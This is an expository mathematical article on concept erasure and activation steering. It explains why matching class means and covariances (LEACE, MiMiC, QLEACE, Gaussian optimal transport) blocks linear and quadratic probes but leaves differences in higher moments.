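# When matching means and covariances fails to remove a concept from a model's representations

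## What it means to remove a concept from a representation

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal activations so that no classifier can predict a chosen property of the input from them. The property might be the gender of the person a text describes or the dialect of a tweet. Erasure has uses in fairness, where a company that screens résumés may not want its software to act on gender, and in interpretability, where researchers delete a property and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Privacy is a more recent motive. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share activations computed from chest X-rays instead of the images, and that want those activations to support one diagnosis without disclosing past treatment. Steering, a related practice, edits the same activations to move the model's behaviour in a wanted direction, for instance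 away from toxic text.

Many methods for both jobs compare the activations of two groups of inputs and shift one or both groups until their averages match. A stronger edit also matches the covariances, so that the groups have the same spread as well as the same centre. Whether the group difference is then gone from the activations depends on what "gone" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

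### Representations and probes

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of $d$ activations for an input, called the input's representation at that layer. For BERT, a small language model from 2018 that much of this research still uses, $d$ is 768. A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as gender, whose values divide the representations into classes.

A common test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web in 2019, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used a version with 399,423 biographies. They ran each biography through BERT with its weights frozen and kept one final-layer vector. These vectors form two clouds of points in 768 dimensions, one for men and one for women. Each cloud is a sample from a class-conditional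 distribution, which is the distribution of representations among inputs that share one value of the concept. If $X$ is the representation and $Z$ is the concept, the two distributions are $P(X \mid Z = 0)$ and $P(X \mid Z = 1)$.

To find out whether the clouds differ, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the coordinates, $a^\top x + c$. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can draw curved boundaries. On the unedited BERT vectors, Saillenfest and Lemberger's nonlinear probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, where chance is 53.5%. Occupation could be predicted from the same vectors with 80.0% accuracy. A good eraser has to bring the gender accuracy down to about 53.5% and leave the occupation accuracy roughly unchanged. Leakage is the amount by which a probe still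 beats chance after the edit.

The result of a probe test depends on whether the probe was trained before or after the edit. A frozen probe is trained on the original vectors and not updated, while a fresh probe is trained on the edited ones. Adding the same large vector to every representation will typically make a frozen linear probe put every biography on one side of its boundary and score near chance. A fresh probe will still recover gender as easily as before, because the representations for both genders shifted by the same amount. Showing that a concept has been erased therefore requires a fresh probe. Frozen probes are more informative about steering, where the rest of the network is also left unchanged.

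### Means, covariances and higher moments

A moment is an average of products of coordinates. The first-order moment is the mean,

$$\mu_z = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z],$$

which is the centre of the cloud for class $z$. The second-order moments make up the covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma_z = \mathbb{E}[XX^\top \mid Z = z] - \mu_z \mu_z^\top.$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. The matrix therefore describes the width and tilt of the cloud of points. Third-order moments, $\mathbb{E}[X_i X_j X_k \mid Z = z]$, reflect lopsidedness, and fourth-order moments reflect features such as heavy tails.

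The number of distinct moments grows quickly with their order. A 768-dimensional representation has 768 means, 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, and about 75.8 million distinct third-order moments. This partly explains why methods that match moments one order at a time tend to stop at the second order.

### Three goals that share one name

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, supplied the definition that keeps the goals apart. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers. A representation has guardedness with respect to $\mathcal{V}$ if no classifier in the family predicts the concept better than a constant guess, that is, a guess that ignores the representation altogether. They measure any shortfall by

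$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X).$$

The first term on the right is the lowest average log loss that a constant guess can reach, and the second is the lowest that a classifier in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach with access to $X$. Perfect guardedness means that the difference is zero. In practice, the difference only has to be below some small $\varepsilon$. Whether a concept counts as removed therefore depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$.

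The least demanding choice is the family of linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate how weak this choice can be with four clusters of points in a plane, one in each quadrant. If women's biographies fill the top-right and bottom-left clusters and men's fill the other two, all with equal weight, then both groups have their mean at the origin, and a logistic regression fitted to the points makes the same prediction for every point. But the product $x_1 x_2$ is positive for every woman's biography and negative for every man's, so a simple nonlinear probe classifies them all correctly.

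Even a pipeline of linear models can recover the concept here. Ravfogel and colleagues construct a four-class linear classifier whose predicted label identifies the quadrant, which determines the gender. The guarantee fails because choosing the highest-scoring class is not a linear operation. They also prove that, under a restriction on the form of the model, a downstream classifier with only two classes cannot leak the concept in this way.

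A more ambitious goal is to enlarge $\mathcal{V}$ to some stated family, such as all quadratic functions of the coordinates, which would cover the quadrant example. The guarantee still applies only to that family, which can be narrower than one would expect. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) discusses erasers that send each representation through a fixed nonlinear feature map and then erase linearly in the new space. These protect against adversaries that are linear in that space, but an adversary that looks for nonlinear patterns there can still succeed. The term "nonlinear erasure" is therefore imprecise unless one specifies which nonlinear classifiers it covers.

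The third goal is statistical independence. Here the two class-conditional distributions are identical,

$$P(X \mid Z = 0) = P(X \mid Z = 1),$$

the mutual information $I(X; Z)$ is zero, and no classifier of any kind beats chance. Akbari and colleagues describe the step from linear dependence to full dependence in terms of pairs of functions. Two variables are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of the coordinates of one correlates with some weighted sum of the other's. Replace the weighted sums with functions $f(X)$ and $g(Z)$ from a sufficiently rich class, and independence means that no pair $f, g$ has a nonzero covariance.

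Independence alone is easy to achieve. An eraser that outputs random vectors does it, and destroys everything else in the process. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, define perfect erasure as zero mutual information and then ask how much of the original can survive. For representations that take finitely many values, they show that an edited representation $X'$ with $I(X'; Z) = 0$ satisfies

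$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid Z).$$

An erased representation can keep at most as much information about the original as the uncertainty that remains about the original once the concept is known. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) defines "perfect nonlinear guardedness" as requiring the erased representation to be independent of the concept and to keep as much information about the original as any independent representation could.

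A probe can show that a representation and a concept are not independent, but its failure doesn't establish independence, because a better probe might succeed. Akbari and colleagues therefore run several nonlinear classifiers and report the highest accuracy. Simai and colleagues supplement their probes with a statistical test of dependence, and on Bias in Bios they treat a gender accuracy of around 56% as approximately chance.

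### When a linear probe fails

For linear probes there is an exact condition, and it involves only the means. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the class means coincide:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } z.$$

If the class means coincide, then any linear score $a^\top X + c$ has the same average in every class. The usual losses for training probes are convex, so within each class the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score. Replacing the probe's scores with that average, which is a constant, therefore does not increase the loss.

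For the converse, take logistic regression with a concept coded 0 or 1. Start from the best constant guess, with all the weights $a$ at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is then

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of class 1. If the means differ, this slope is nonzero, and a small step in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ already improves on the constant.

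The phrase "no better than a constant guess" refers to the loss, so a linear rule may still predict the concept well. Suppose a coordinate equals 0 for every man, while for women it equals −1 in nine cases out of ten and 9 in the tenth. Both averages are 0, so a fitted logistic regression returns a constant. Yet the rule "below −0.5 means female" is also linear, and it is right 95% of the time when the two genders are equally common. He and colleagues make the corresponding point about measures of how well a probe ranks one class above the other, where a linear score can still be informative when the means are equal. However, a linear probe outputs a constant and ranks at chance if it is fitted to optimality with a strictly convex loss on the same data used to equalize the means.

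The guarantee has two further limits. It applies only to the data used to fit the eraser, so on new biographies the means will be close but not identical. It also applies only to the pooled population. The average man and the average woman may have the same representation over all 28 occupations while the averages for male and female nurses still differ. He et al. prove that when a binary attribute and a binary task label are associated, a representation can have linear guardedness both overall and within each task group only if it gives up its linear signal for the task.

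LEACE, the method the 2023 paper is named after, is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). It makes the class means equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Fitting the map requires labelled examples, but using it does not, because the same formula applies to every input.

### Erasure and steering

Erasure is the wrong aim for some concepts. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) give the example of toxicity in *Representation Surgery*. If an edit removes the difference between toxic and non-toxic text from a model's representations, the model may lose the ability to tell the two apart and could even produce toxic text more often. A developer wants the output to be non-toxic every time. That calls for steering, which makes the representations of one class behave like those of another.

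A steering function in their sense changes only the class it starts from:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} Wx + b & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to the source class} \\ x & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to the target class.} \end{cases}$$

Such a map is label-dependent, meaning that someone has to know or guess the class of each input before applying the edit. In their experiments on biographies, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network to predict gender, with 96.8% accuracy. To steer a model away from toxic text, they edited activations that lay closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

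The mathematics of the two aims overlaps a good deal. If steering brings the mean of the source class to the mean of the target class, the equal-means theorem applies and the result has linear guardedness. Singh and colleagues show that the smallest affine edit that does this is a plain shift,

$$x \mapsto x + \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}},$$

known as mean matching. Practitioners were already adding "steering vectors" of this sort to activations before anyone had shown in what sense they were optimal.

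Erasure and steering still place different requirements on the edited vector. Simai and colleagues write a representation as $x = f(u, c)$, where $c$ is the value of the concept and $u$ is everything else about the input. Erasure should keep $u$ and drop $c$, while steering should return $f(u, c')$, the representation that the same input would have had with the concept switched to $c'$. The erased representation of a biography need not resemble that of any real biography, but the rest of the network should process a steered one as it would an ordinary member of the target class.

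Mean matching shifts each class without changing its shape. The male and female biographies then have the same mean, but any differences in their covariances and higher moments remain, and the quadrant example is unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore also required equal covariances and derived the affine map that meets both requirements. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the equal-means theorem to higher moments, showing that no polynomial probe of degree $N$ can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal moments up to order $N$. Matching means and covariances therefore prevents every quadratic probe, including the product $x_1 x_2$, from beating a constant guess.

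If the activations of both classes were Gaussian, matching their means and covariances would make the two distributions identical, because the mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian. But a trained network's activations are not guaranteed to be Gaussian. How much matching covariances adds to matching means, and how much a nonlinear probe or the network's later layers can still recover, depends on how much of the difference between the classes lies beyond the mean and covariance.

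## The affine map that equalizes means and covariances

Matching the means of two classes only requires adding a vector. Matching their covariances as well requires stretching or squeezing the cloud of points, and there are many ways to do that. Let $m$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the class to edit, and let $m'$ and $\Sigma'$ be the mean and covariance matrix it should have afterwards. In one dimension, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, the obvious edit is

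$$x \mapsto m' + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(x - m),$$

which centres the data, rescales it and moves it to the new mean. The only other affine map with the same effect on the mean and variance uses $-\sigma'/\sigma$, so it also mirrors the data.

In $d$ dimensions the edit becomes

$$T(x) = m' + A(x - m)$$

for some $d \times d$ matrix $A$. The edited class has mean $m'$ whatever $A$ is, and its covariance is $A \Sigma A^\top$. So $A$ has to satisfy

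$$A \Sigma A^\top = \Sigma'.$$

The formulas below assume that both covariance matrices are invertible. When the covariances are estimated from data, invertibility requires at least $d + 1$ examples per class (769 for BERT), and an accurate estimate requires far more.

### Whitening, rotating and recolouring

One solution has two steps. Multiplying the centred data by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives every direction variance 1 and removes all correlations, which statisticians call whitening. Multiplying the result by $\Sigma'^{1/2}$ then gives it the covariance $\Sigma'$, which is called recolouring. (Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with nonnegative eigenvalues whose square is $\Sigma$.)

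The covariance of whitened data is the same in every direction, so a rotation or reflection between the two steps makes no difference to the final covariance. For any orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning one with $RR^\top = I$, the matrix

$$A_R = \Sigma'^{1/2} R\, \Sigma^{-1/2}$$

solves the equation. There are no other solutions: if $A \Sigma A^\top = \Sigma'$, then $R = \Sigma'^{-1/2} A\, \Sigma^{1/2}$ satisfies $RR^\top = I$. An orthogonal matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, so for a 768-dimensional representation the solutions form a family with 294,528 degrees of freedom.

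The members of this family produce the same mean and covariance but move the individual points by very different amounts. Suppose both means are zero and the covariance has to change from $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$. Halving the first coordinate and doubling the second does this, with $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/2, 2)$. A point $(x_1, x_2)$ then moves by $(-x_1/2,\; x_2)$, and the mean squared distance is

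$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 4 + 1 = 2.$$

Swapping the two coordinates also gives the covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, but it moves each point by $(x_2 - x_1,\; x_1 - x_2)$, so the mean squared distance is $2(4 + 1) = 10$. Rotating by an angle $\theta$ between whitening and recolouring gives a mean squared distance of $10 - 8\cos\theta$, which reaches 18 at a half turn. If the two coordinates encode different properties of the input, the swap also exchanges those properties, but this can't be detected from the mean or covariance.

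### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the theory of how to turn one distribution into another at the least cost. When the cost of moving a point is the squared distance it travels, the least average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$ is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance,

$$W_2^2(P, Q) = \inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^2,$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a random vector $X$ with distribution $P$ and a random vector $Y$ with distribution $Q$. Such a pairing, or coupling, may send part of the probability at one point to one place and the rest to another. If $P$ has a density, this splitting is unnecessary, and the best coupling is a map $Y = T(X)$.

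A map is optimal exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function. Several groups contributed to this result in the 1980s and 1990s, and *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2015) reviews it. In one dimension, the gradients of convex functions are the nondecreasing functions, so optimal transport never reverses the order of two points. The mirrored solution with $-\sigma'/\sigma$ reverses their order, so it is not optimal. The linear map $x \mapsto Ax$ is the gradient of a convex function, namely $\tfrac{1}{2} x^\top A x$, if and only if $A$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

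Only one member of the family $A_R$ meets this condition. To find it, drop the transpose from the covariance equation, which leaves $A \Sigma A = \Sigma'$, and multiply both sides by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ on the left and on the right:

$$\left(\Sigma^{1/2} A\, \Sigma^{1/2}\right)^2 = \Sigma^{1/2} \Sigma' \Sigma^{1/2}.$$

The matrix in brackets is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the right-hand side has exactly one square root of that kind. Call it $K$. Then

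$$K = \left(\Sigma^{1/2} \Sigma' \Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad A = \Sigma^{-1/2} K\, \Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Substituting this back confirms that it gives the right covariance:

$$A \Sigma A = \Sigma^{-1/2} K \left(\Sigma^{-1/2} \Sigma\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\right) K\, \Sigma^{-1/2} = \Sigma^{-1/2} K^2\, \Sigma^{-1/2} = \Sigma'.$$

If the original class is Gaussian, its image under an affine map is also Gaussian, and its mean and covariance determine it completely. So $T$ maps $N(m, \Sigma)$ onto $N(m', \Sigma')$, with the smallest possible mean squared distance between points and their images.

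Because $A$ is symmetric, it has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and the edit stretches or shrinks the data along each of them. In these coordinates the two Gaussians have the same correlation matrix, and the transport problem splits into $d$ separate one-dimensional problems. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2025) use this fact in *Quadratic Wasserstein distance between Gaussian laws revisited with correlation* to give a short derivation of the Gaussian distance.

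The same map can be written in the whitening form, with a particular rotation $R$. When both means are zero, the cost of any $A_R$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - A_R X\|^2 = \left\|\Sigma^{1/2} - \Sigma'^{1/2} R\right\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ denotes the sum of squared entries. The transport map uses the $R$ that makes this smallest, as del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions*. If $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ commute, as diagonal matrices do, the best $R$ is the identity, and plain whitening and recolouring is already optimal. In general it isn't. Take

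$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 33 \\ 33 & 109 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma' = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -33 \\ -33 & 109 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Plain whitening and recolouring costs 72 here. Inserting a rotation of about 33 degrees gives the transport map, which costs just under 40.

### The distance between two Gaussians

The cost of the map follows by expanding the square. The difference between the means contributes $\|m - m'\|^2$, and the rest is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma') - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since $\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2} A\, \Sigma^{1/2}) = \mathrm{tr}(K)$,

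$$W_2^2\big(N(m, \Sigma),\, N(m', \Sigma')\big) = \|m - m'\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma') - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma^{1/2} \Sigma' \Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The three trace terms together form the squared Bures distance between the covariance matrices. In one dimension it reduces to $(\sigma - \sigma')^2$. In the example with $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, $K$ is twice the identity, so the formula gives $5 + 5 - 8 = 2$, which matches the direct calculation.

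Dowson and Landau (1982) derived this distance in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions* and showed that the covariance part is itself a metric on covariance matrices. Singh and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by Knott and Smith for the map.

### A lower bound for any two distributions

The activations of a trained network need not be Gaussian, so it matters how much of this survives without that assumption. A short argument, which Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues use in their work on averaging distributions, settles the question. For any two vectors $x$ and $y$ and any positive definite $A$,

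$$x^\top A x + y^\top A^{-1} y - 2x^\top y = \left\|A^{1/2} x - A^{-1/2} y\right\|^2 \ge 0,$$

with equality only if $y = Ax$. Now let $X$ and $Y$ be random vectors with mean zero and covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$, coupled in any way at all, and let $A$ be the matrix derived above. Taking averages gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[X^\top Y] \le \mathrm{tr}(A \Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(A^{-1} \Sigma') = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(K),$$

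because $A^{-1}\Sigma' = \Sigma A$. The average squared distance between $X$ and $Y$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma') - 2\,\mathbb{E}[X^\top Y]$, so it cannot be smaller than the Bures term. Putting the means back, for any $P$ and $Q$ with these means and covariances,

$$W_2^2(P, Q) \ge W_2^2\big(N(m, \Sigma),\, N(m', \Sigma')\big).$$

Equality holds only if $Y = AX$ with probability one, which means that the affine map itself carries $P$ onto $Q$.

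This inequality is usually named after Gelbrich, who published it in 1990. Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023) note in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* that it already follows from Dowson and Landau's result and that Gelbrich added conditions for equality. Quirke and Belrose take the equality condition from a 1996 paper by Cuesta-Albertos, Matrán-Bea and Tuero-Diaz, who also proved such lower bounds in infinite-dimensional spaces.

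The argument does not assume that $Y$ is an affine function of $X$, or even a function of $X$. So the affine map changes the representations less, in average squared distance, than any other edit that gives the class mean $m'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$. This includes random edits and nonlinear ones, such as a neural network trained to produce the same mean and covariance.

The map gives the edited class the same mean and covariance as $Q$, but the two distributions may have nothing else in common. Because the map is the gradient of a convex function, it is always an optimal transport from $P$ to the distribution it produces, even when that distribution is not $Q$. If the map's mean squared displacement is strictly less than $W_2^2(P, Q)$, as the inequality allows, then the edited class does not have the distribution $Q$.

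### When the affine map reaches the target

Gelbrich showed that equality holds beyond the Gaussian case, for two elliptical distributions whose densities fall off with distance from the centre in the same way. A distribution is elliptical if its density is constant on ellipsoids around its centre.

The affine map does not always carry one class onto another, even when both are stretched copies of a common shape. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues had claimed that it does for any common shape, provided the stretching matrices are symmetric and positive definite. In November 2026, del Barrio and colleagues, a group that included three of the original authors, withdrew the claim and proved that equality holds for every pair of such copies only if the common shape looks the same after every rotation. The map whitens the data, rotates it and then recolours it, so the edited class fails to match the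 other class unless that rotation leaves the whitened shape unchanged.

Aldrigo (2026) had constructed a small counterexample to a related claim in *On the closure under barycenters of location-scatter families with a normalized generator*. It starts from three points in the plane with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and stretches them in two ways to produce two classes. Their covariance matrices are the $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ of the 33-degree example. Applying the transport formula to the first class gives these positions:

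| Probability | First class | First class after the edit | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | (1.75, 5.57) | (−1.61, 5.53) | (−0.25, 1.10) |
| 30% | (−0.49, −1.14) | (0.17, −1.04) | (−2.49, 7.81) |
| 10% | (−9.00, −30.00) | (9.18, −30.05) | (9.00, −30.00) |

The edited first class has the same mean and covariance as the second class, but the two share no points. The edit moves the first class by a mean squared distance of about 40, whereas turning it into the second class requires at least 48. No map achieves that minimum, because the optimal coupling splits the heaviest point and sends half of its probability to each of two places. After the edit, the squared Wasserstein distance between the two classes is still about 9.7. Aldrigo also replaces the three points with small discs, so the counterexample does not depend on the distributions being discrete.

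### MiMiC: moving one class onto another

Singh and colleagues derived the same matrix in a different way. They looked for the affine steering function that gives the two classes equal means and second moments while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. The solution leaves the target class unchanged and applies $T$ to the source class.

The map is called MiMiC, for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals", and it coincides with the optimal transport map between Gaussians. The derivation does not need to assume that the activations are Gaussian because, as the lower bound shows, the smallest change that matches the means and covariances depends only on those means and covariances. The term "counterfactual" overstates what the map does. It moves each source vector to a nearby vector so that the mapped vectors together have the target mean and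 covariance, but the optimization does not involve what the network would have computed for a rewritten text.

MiMiC depends on labels because $T$ must be applied only to the class being moved. In the example with $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/2, 2)$, applying $T$ to the target class would change its covariance from the desired $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(1/4, 16)$. The user also has to choose which class to move. Singh and colleagues moved male biographies towards female ones, and in preliminary experiments the direction made little difference to their results.

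At about the same time, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to images in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They gave images from one class the mean and covariance of another, to test which statistics an image classifier relies on as it trains. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, this takes 90 maps, one for each ordered pair of classes. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, not far below the number of training images per class, so the estimated covariance matrices are noisy. They therefore used a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. Anyone who fits MiMiC to wide layers with few labelled examples has the same problem, because the formula inverts $\Sigma$, and inversion magnifies errors in the directions where the variance is small.

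### QLEACE: moving every class to a barycenter

Erasure has no natural target class, especially when the concept has more than two values. Any mean and covariance shared by all classes would stop quadratic probes, so Quirke and Belrose chose the pair that requires the smallest edit overall. Their method, QLEACE, is a quadratic extension of LEACE, but unlike LEACE, its edit depends on each example's class label.

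Let class $i$ have mean $m_i$, covariance $\Sigma_i$ and share $\lambda_i$ of the data. Suppose first that someone has already fixed the common target. By the lower bound, the cheapest edit for each class is then the affine map to that target, at a cost equal to the distance between two Gaussians. Choosing the best target therefore means minimizing

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, W_2^2\big(N(m_i, \Sigma_i),\, N(\bar m, S)\big)$$

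over $\bar m$ and $S$. The minimizer is the Gaussian barycenter, the counterpart for distributions of a weighted average of points. Its mean is the ordinary average $\bar m = \sum_i \lambda_i m_i$, and its covariance is the only positive definite solution of the fixed-point equation

$$S = \sum_i \lambda_i \left(S^{1/2} \Sigma_i\, S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

QLEACE then moves each class to this target with its own affine map,

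$$T_i(x) = \bar m + \Sigma_i^{-1/2} \left(\Sigma_i^{1/2} S\, \Sigma_i^{1/2}\right)^{1/2} \Sigma_i^{-1/2} (x - m_i).$$

The fixed-point equation is easier to interpret if we multiply both sides by $S^{-1/2}$ on the left and on the right. Each term on the right-hand side becomes the transport matrix from the barycenter to class $i$, and the weighted average of these matrices must be the identity. So if we map a point of the barycenter to every class, the weighted average of the resulting points is the original point. Similarly, the displacements from the ordinary mean of a set of numbers to those numbers sum to zero.

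In general the equation has no closed-form solution. Quirke and Belrose solve it with an iteration due to Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues. It starts from any positive definite $S_0$ and repeats

$$S_{n+1} = S_n^{-1/2} \left(\sum_i \lambda_i \left(S_n^{1/2} \Sigma_i\, S_n^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)^2 S_n^{-1/2}.$$

Each step computes the transport maps from the current guess to all the classes, averages the maps and applies the average to the guess. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues proved that the guesses converge to the barycenter's covariance, and in their simulations they converged quickly.

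When the covariance matrices commute, no iteration is needed, because the solution averages the standard deviations: $S^{1/2} = \sum_i \lambda_i \Sigma_i^{1/2}$. For two equally common classes with covariances $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, the standard deviations average to 1.5 in both directions, so $S = \mathrm{diag}(2.25, 2.25)$. This is slightly smaller than the average of the two covariance matrices, $\mathrm{diag}(2.5, 2.5)$. QLEACE multiplies the first class by $\mathrm{diag}(3/4, 3/2)$ and the second by $\mathrm{diag}(3/2, 3/4)$, which moves every representation, by a mean squared distance of 0.5. MiMiC would move only half of them, by a mean squared distance of 2, or 1 averaged over the whole dataset.

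More generally, if the source class makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data and the two Gaussians are a distance $D$ apart, the mean squared change to the representations is $\lambda D^2$ for MiMiC and $\lambda(1 - \lambda)D^2$ for QLEACE. QLEACE always makes the smaller edit on average, but it changes both classes, so it suits erasure better than steering.

QLEACE uses the barycenter of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the classes, not the barycenter of the classes themselves, so the edited classes can still differ in their higher moments. The true barycenter can even differ in shape from the classes. In Aldrigo's example, each class consists of three points but their equally weighted barycenter has four, so no affine map could carry either class onto it.

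### Mean matching as a special case

If the two covariance matrices are already equal, then $K = \Sigma$ and $A$ is the identity. The map reduces to a shift by $m' - m$, the Bures term vanishes, and MiMiC becomes mean matching. QLEACE becomes a shift of each class to the overall mean. EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, had separately derived this shift as the smallest edit that removes all linear information when the class of every input is known. If there are two equally common classes, this shift moves each halfway towards the other.

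In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) use the equal-covariance case to explain what practitioners implicitly assume when they steer a language model by adding a difference of means. This shift transports the source class exactly onto the target class if the target is a displaced copy of the source, whatever shape they share. Abdullaev and colleagues object that activations often form several clusters, which one global shift cannot align.

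Two classes with equal covariances can still differ by more than a shift. Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026), in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, calculate how much the Gaussian formula underestimates the distance between two elliptical distributions that fall off at different rates. One example, in 100 dimensions, compares a Gaussian with a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. If the two have the same mean and the same covariance matrix, with variances that add up to 10,000, the Gaussian formula gives a distance of zero and the affine map leaves every point where it is. The actual squared distance is about 3,300.

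## What equal means and covariances guarantee, and what they leave

After MiMiC or QLEACE, no quadratic probe can beat a constant guess, because the classes have the same mean and the same covariance matrix. The short proof of this theorem by Quirke and Belrose shows which other probes can still succeed.

### Why no quadratic probe beats a constant guess

A polynomial probe of degree $N$ scores each class with a constant plus a weighted sum of products of at most $N$ coordinates. Linear probes have degree 1. At degree 2, each class's score for a 768-dimensional representation has 768 weights for single coordinates and 295,296 for squares and products of pairs.

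Collect all these products in one long vector $\psi(x)$. With two coordinates and degree 2, for example,

$$\psi(x) = (x_1,\; x_2,\; x_1^2,\; x_1 x_2,\; x_2^2).$$

The scores are then $\eta(x) = b + W\psi(x)$ for some matrix $W$ and vector $b$. So a polynomial probe on $x$ is a linear probe on $\psi(x)$, and the moments of class $z$ up to order $N$ are the entries of the mean $\mathbb{E}[\psi(X) \mid Z = z]$. The theorem therefore follows from the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, with $\psi(X)$ in place of $X$.

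Suppose that all classes have the same moments up to order $N$, and let $m$ be their common mean of $\psi(X)$. Let $\ell(\eta, z)$ be a loss that is convex in the scores. The average loss of the probe is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\eta(X), Z)] = \sum_z P(Z = z)\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(\eta(X), z) \mid Z = z].$$

Within a class the label is fixed and only the scores vary. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the value of the function at the average, so

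$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\eta(X), z) \mid Z = z] \;\ge\; \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z = z],\, z\big) = \ell(b + Wm,\, z).$$

Summing over the classes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\eta(X), Z)] \;\ge\; \sum_z P(Z = z)\; \ell(b + Wm,\, z).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that outputs the scores $b + Wm$ for every input. This is a constant guess, so its loss is at least that of the best constant guess. This holds for every $W$ and $b$, which proves the first half of the theorem.

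The converse needs more than convexity. Take cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. Its derivative with respect to the score of class $j$ is $p_j - 1$ for examples in class $j$ and $p_j$ for all others. The best constant guess sets each $p_j$ to the share $\pi_j$ of that class in the data. If no polynomial probe improves on this guess, then a small change in the weight on any product $\psi_i$ must leave the loss unchanged to first order:

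$$0 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_j - \mathbf{1}\{Z = j\})\, \psi_i(X)\big] = \pi_j \big(\mathbb{E}[\psi_i(X)] - \mathbb{E}[\psi_i(X) \mid Z = j]\big).$$

Since $\pi_j$ is positive, every moment of class $j$ up to order $N$ equals the corresponding moment of the whole dataset. Conversely, if any of these moments differs between classes, some polynomial probe of degree $N$ has a lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess.

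Quirke and Belrose prove the converse for a somewhat wider group of losses, but it fails for some convex losses, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines. If 90% of the examples belong to one class and the means differ only slightly, a linear probe can minimize the hinge loss by always predicting the common class.

For $N = 2$, the theorem covers several familiar ways of telling two groups apart. A vector's squared length and its squared distance from any fixed point are both quadratic functions of its coordinates. So is the score of a classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class and compares the likelihoods. After matching, that classifier would fit the same Gaussian to both classes.

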